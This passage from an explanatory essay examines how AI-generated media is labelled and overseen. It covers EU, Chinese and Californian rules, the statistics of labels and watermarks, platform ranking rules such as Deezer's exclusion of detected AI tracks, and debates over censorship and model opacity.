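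There is also evidence that people trust unlabelled items too much when other items are labelled. Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. Participants found false claims with human-made images more credible when AI-generated images carried labels. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2020, in an older experiment with fact-checking labels. People were willing to share 30% of false headlines when no headline had a warning. When some false headlines had warnings, people were willing to share 36% of the false headlines without warnings.

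How much a missing label should reassure a viewer depends on how complete the labelling is. Let *p* be the prevalence of generated items and *l* the share of them that carry a label. If no human-made item has one, the chance that an unlabelled item is generated is

p(1 − l) / (1 − p·l)

| Generated items that carry a label | Chance that an unlabelled item is generated, if prevalence is 25% |
|---|---|
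| 0% | 25% |
| 33% | 18% |
| 61% | 12% |
| 95% | 2% |

The audits suggest that labelling is far from complete, so a missing label is only modest evidence that an item is human-made. If labelling becomes nearly complete, people will have good reason to trust unlabelled items, and the few remaining unlabelled fakes may become more persuasive.

Some studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that labelled posts get less engagement, which also gives creators a reason not to label their own work. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) proposes disclosures that describe how a creator used AI, combined with automated detection and information about the creator's reputation. These disclosures could distinguish a grammar check from a wholly generated video, but they would also give people more to read as they scroll.

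### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer generative systems to mark text, images, sound and video so that software can recognise them as machine-generated, and to provide a way to detect the marks. Organisations that use the systems professionally must visibly label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest.

These rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Those that don't now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

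The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, describe several limits on these duties:

- A person who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity does not have to label it, even when posting it on social media.
- A platform that only distributes other people's items has no labelling duty under Article 50. The Commission encourages it to preserve marks and labels.
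- A text needs no visible label if a person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least include fact-checking.
- The marking duty does not apply to recommender systems that only select or rank existing items.

A newspaper that publishes an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council decision must label it unless an editor has checked the facts. This is a sensible incentive to check, and under the guidelines, quick approvals and purely grammatical checks do not qualify for the exemption. But readers cannot see how carefully the editor worked, and a lack of visible labels in newspapers does not show that reporters are avoiding AI.

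The Digital Services Act also gives the largest platforms some responsibility for deepfakes. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks to elections, public health and other public interests. The law lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not strictly require them.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 50, and it includes an optional EU icon for labels. According to the Commission, the code had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Runway and ByteDance were not on the list, but companies that do not sign must still obey the law.

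A signature is weak evidence of compliance. Tests of files are better evidence, and they suggest that generators mark pictures and videos more reliably than platforms show those marks. Detection is further behind. In August 2026 Indicator found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled five of the six. Many of the systems still had four months to comply, so the test should be worth repeating after the deadline. Text marking is also catching up. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in August how it would mark Claude's text.

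### Why Article 14 reaches few media systems

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer to full oversight. It requires developers to design certain systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. It also mentions the need for overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

But Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, which excludes most recommender systems and most generators of articles, songs and pictures. An employer's program for ranking cover letters would usually count, because employment is a high-risk field, but a program that writes the letters would not. Systems intended to influence how people vote are among the few media systems that could qualify.

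The EU has also postponed these duties. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Even once they apply, Article 14 would do little about a slow loss of variety, because it concerns the oversight of individual systems, not the combined output of many.

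### Rules in China and California

China gives platforms more to do. Rules in force since 1 September 2025 require companies to add visible labels to many kinds of generated content, and to put data in the file that identify the company. People who post such content must declare it. Platforms then have to check each file and choose a label according to the evidence:

| Evidence | Label |
|---|---|
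| The file's data identify it as generated | Generated |
| The file has no such data, but the user declares it as generated | Possibly generated |
| Neither applies, but the platform finds other signs of generation | Suspected to be generated |

This system gives viewers more information than a single label, because it distinguishes a well-supported claim from a suspicion. It also reduces privacy. A company may supply an item without a visible label if a user asks, but it must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. In a country that punishes political speech, such records could help the authorities identify a satirist.

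The audits by Indicator and by Rijsbosch and colleagues covered platforms that do not serve mainland China, so they provide no evidence about compliance there.

California requires large providers to put hidden marks in generated pictures, video and sound, and to offer users a visible label. From January 2027, the state will also require large platforms to show provenance data and forbid them from knowingly removing it. These platform rules would address the failure the audits found more directly than Article 50 does.

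### Watching more than single items

Labeling every item correctly would not stop the culture as a whole from drifting. Noticing and correcting that drift requires people who look at whole collections or who can change what reaches an audience.

| Method | Who watches | What they can see | What they can change | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public measurement | Researchers or a statistical office | Prevalence and variety in a sample | Nothing directly | Weeks or months |
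| Outside audits | Auditors and regulators | Whether a platform follows its rules | Regulators can order changes and impose fines | Months or years |
| Ranking rules | The platform's staff | What its software recommends | What all its users see | Hours or days after a decision |
| Human curation | Editors, librarians and critics | The items they examine | What their own audience finds | Days or weeks |
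| User controls | Each user | Their own feed and search results | Only their own feed and search results | Immediately |

Public measurement could work much like inflation statistics, with somebody drawing a similar sample every month and examining it in the same way. Susser and colleagues suggest using watermarks for this purpose and compare the idea to testing wastewater, which shows how common a disease is without identifying who has it. If a share *w* of all items has a detectable watermark, and a share *m* of generated items has one, then the prevalence is

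p = w / m

If 60% of generated items have a watermark and 6% of all items do, then 10% of all items are generated. But nobody knows exactly what share of generated items have a watermark, because some developers do not use them. If that share rose to 80% while generated items remained 10% of the total, the share of all items with a watermark would rise from 6% to 8%, and an observer could mistake more watermarking for more generated content. Rijsbosch and colleagues face the same difficulty in explaining why newer posts carry more AI labels.

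Watermarks also provide no information about variety, which researchers have to measure by comparing items with an older collection. Researchers can do this with public web pages without the platforms' cooperation, but they need access from the platforms to study what people see in their feeds.

Researchers still have poor access to data on AI labels. EU law entitles some researchers to data from the largest platforms, but the official data feeds leave out AI labels, so Rijsbosch and colleagues had to collect posts through newly created accounts. The EU's public database of moderation decisions didn't help much either, because it has no filter for labelling decisions.

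Regulators can force platforms to be more transparent, but the process is slow. In December 2025, two years after opening its case, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Platforms can change their own ranking rules much faster. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed from 2 August 2026. LinkedIn began reducing recommendations of low-quality AI posts at about the same time. A platform could also limit how often it recommends near-copies or items from one uploader, which would protect variety even if the platform didn't know who or what made them.

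Platforms choose and enforce these rules themselves, which is their weakness. A platform that earns money from attention may keep recommending generated videos if they are popular, and it may lose out to competitors if it shows restraint, as the argument about gradual disempowerment predicts. EU law requires platforms to disclose the main criteria their recommender systems use, which helps outsiders notice when the criteria change but gives them no say in the change.

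*Stemming the Flood of Information Pollution* (Hopke, 2026) presents human curation as an antidote to deepfakes. Human curators avoid the problem of volume because they do not have to examine everything. A hundred curators who each choose 50 songs a week would recommend 5,000 songs, enough for most listeners. But Deezer receives up to 630,000 AI-generated tracks a week, along with everything people upload, so a good song by an unknown musician could easily go unheard. The curators would also need to work independently, because they might recommend much the same songs if they all used the same model to draw up their shortlists.

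Most users cannot yet filter out generated media. AI Directory summarises a report by The Verge, which asked Meta, Google, TikTok and Spotify whether they planned to let people hide items labelled as AI-generated. None of the four announced a filter. Pinterest and DeviantArt offer limited controls, but the reporter still saw many pictures that looked AI-made. A filter works only on items that somebody has labelled, and one person's choice to filter barely changes what gets produced.

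### Deezer's exclusion rule and filter

Deezer combines a ranking rule with a user control. It keeps the AI-generated tracks it detects out of algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and it labels albums that contain them. Wendel reports that it had labelled more than 14 million albums by October 2026.

That month it also announced a switch, planned for worldwide release before the end of 2026, that would hide fully AI-generated tracks, albums and related artists from a user's search results. The exclusion rule affects everyone immediately, while the switch will affect only those who turn it on. People often leave settings as they find them, so the exclusion rule will probably have more influence on what listeners hear.

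Both depend on the detector. At Deezer's stated error rates, about 180 of 90,000 AI-generated tracks would go undetected on a peak day. If people upload as many human-made tracks, the detector would also wrongly flag up to nine of those a day, or about 3,300 a year. The filter would make these mistakes more serious for the musicians, because some listeners couldn't find their songs even by searching. The musicians would need a quick and fair way to appeal.

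Deezer can see which tracks are fully generated and who streams them, and it can change what it recommends within days. But its detector is not designed to measure whether songs are becoming more alike. If a band performed a melody written by a model, the recording would contain no traces of the generator. If thousands of bands did this, music could lose variety even though no track broke the rule.

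It is also unclear how much the exclusion rule reduces listening to AI-generated tracks. They have a tiny share of streams on Deezer, but listeners might ignore most of them even if they were recommended. Deezer could test this by recommending the tracks to a small random group of users and comparing what they play with what everyone else plays.

### Censorship and the authority to steer a culture

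Labelling rules, like outright bans, can raise concerns about censorship. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes after Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, sued. The law let people publish parodies if they labelled them in large enough type. The judge found that the label would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video, leaving no room for the parody.

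Supervising a whole culture could be more dangerous, since a government allowed to correct a lack of variety could decide that too many stories are critical of it. A rule against generated text may also affect groups unequally. If people who write in a second language use models more than others do, the rule would suppress more of what they have to say.

One approach is to oversee systems and ranking instead of opinions. An auditor can check whether a platform keeps provenance records, follows its published ranking criteria and treats appeals fairly, without deciding which stories people should read. A limit on near-copies applies to every political party. These rules give officials much less discretion than a power to remove harmful culture would.

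Laws about how platforms recommend content can still threaten free speech, because choosing what to recommend is also a form of expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court wrote that platforms exercise protected editorial judgment when they select and arrange other people's posts in their feeds. An American law that dictated a ranking could therefore violate the platforms' freedom of speech. Requiring disclosure and access for researchers is easier to defend, though such requirements can also go too far.

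Some also object that nobody has the authority to decide what a culture should become, which is a good reason not to appoint a single supervisor. But the staff of a few large platforms already make choices that influence what billions of people see, and few of those viewers had any part in appointing them. Without outside oversight, those choices would stay in private hands.

Elected legislatures have set limited goals for culture before. Since 1996, French radio stations have had to play a minimum share of songs in French, originally 40%. Stations still chose the songs, and voters could press for the law's repeal. But some stations met the quota by repeating a few hits, so in 2016 legislators limited how far the most-played songs could count towards it. This suggests that democratic rules can influence a culture without dictating its contents, but that somebody has to keep checking how the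 rules affect variety.

### Opacity that disclosure leaves in place

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, argue that some effects of generative models follow from how the models work, so disclosure rules cannot remove them. An index points readers to a source, and a signed encyclopedia entry has an author they can challenge. But a language model combines patterns from a vast number of texts before it produces an answer. Neither a citation added afterwards nor an "AI-generated" label reveals how those texts shaped the answer.

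Qadri and colleagues propose changing the systems themselves, for example by limiting a model to searching and summarising a fixed database that people can audit. They also question how much of the models' opacity is unavoidable. Some of it may result from decisions not to publish training data, invest in interpretability or build ways to audit them.

The objection is right about Article 50, which can reveal an item's origin but not why a model produced it. But many cultural problems can be addressed without that explanation. In the earlier example of hospital stories in which nearly every doctor is a man, the developer could adjust the model and researchers could count again without anyone knowing which weights caused the imbalance.

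Measurement works only for patterns that somebody has thought to measure. A model might gradually make stories more forgiving of dishonest characters, for example, while researchers were measuring the stories' vocabulary and the sex of the doctors in them. Interpretability methods might reveal a tendency that no one was looking for, but they can currently trace only a few outputs at a time. Until these methods improve, having many independent critics and readers helps, because they are more likely than a fixed set of measurements to notice something unexpected.
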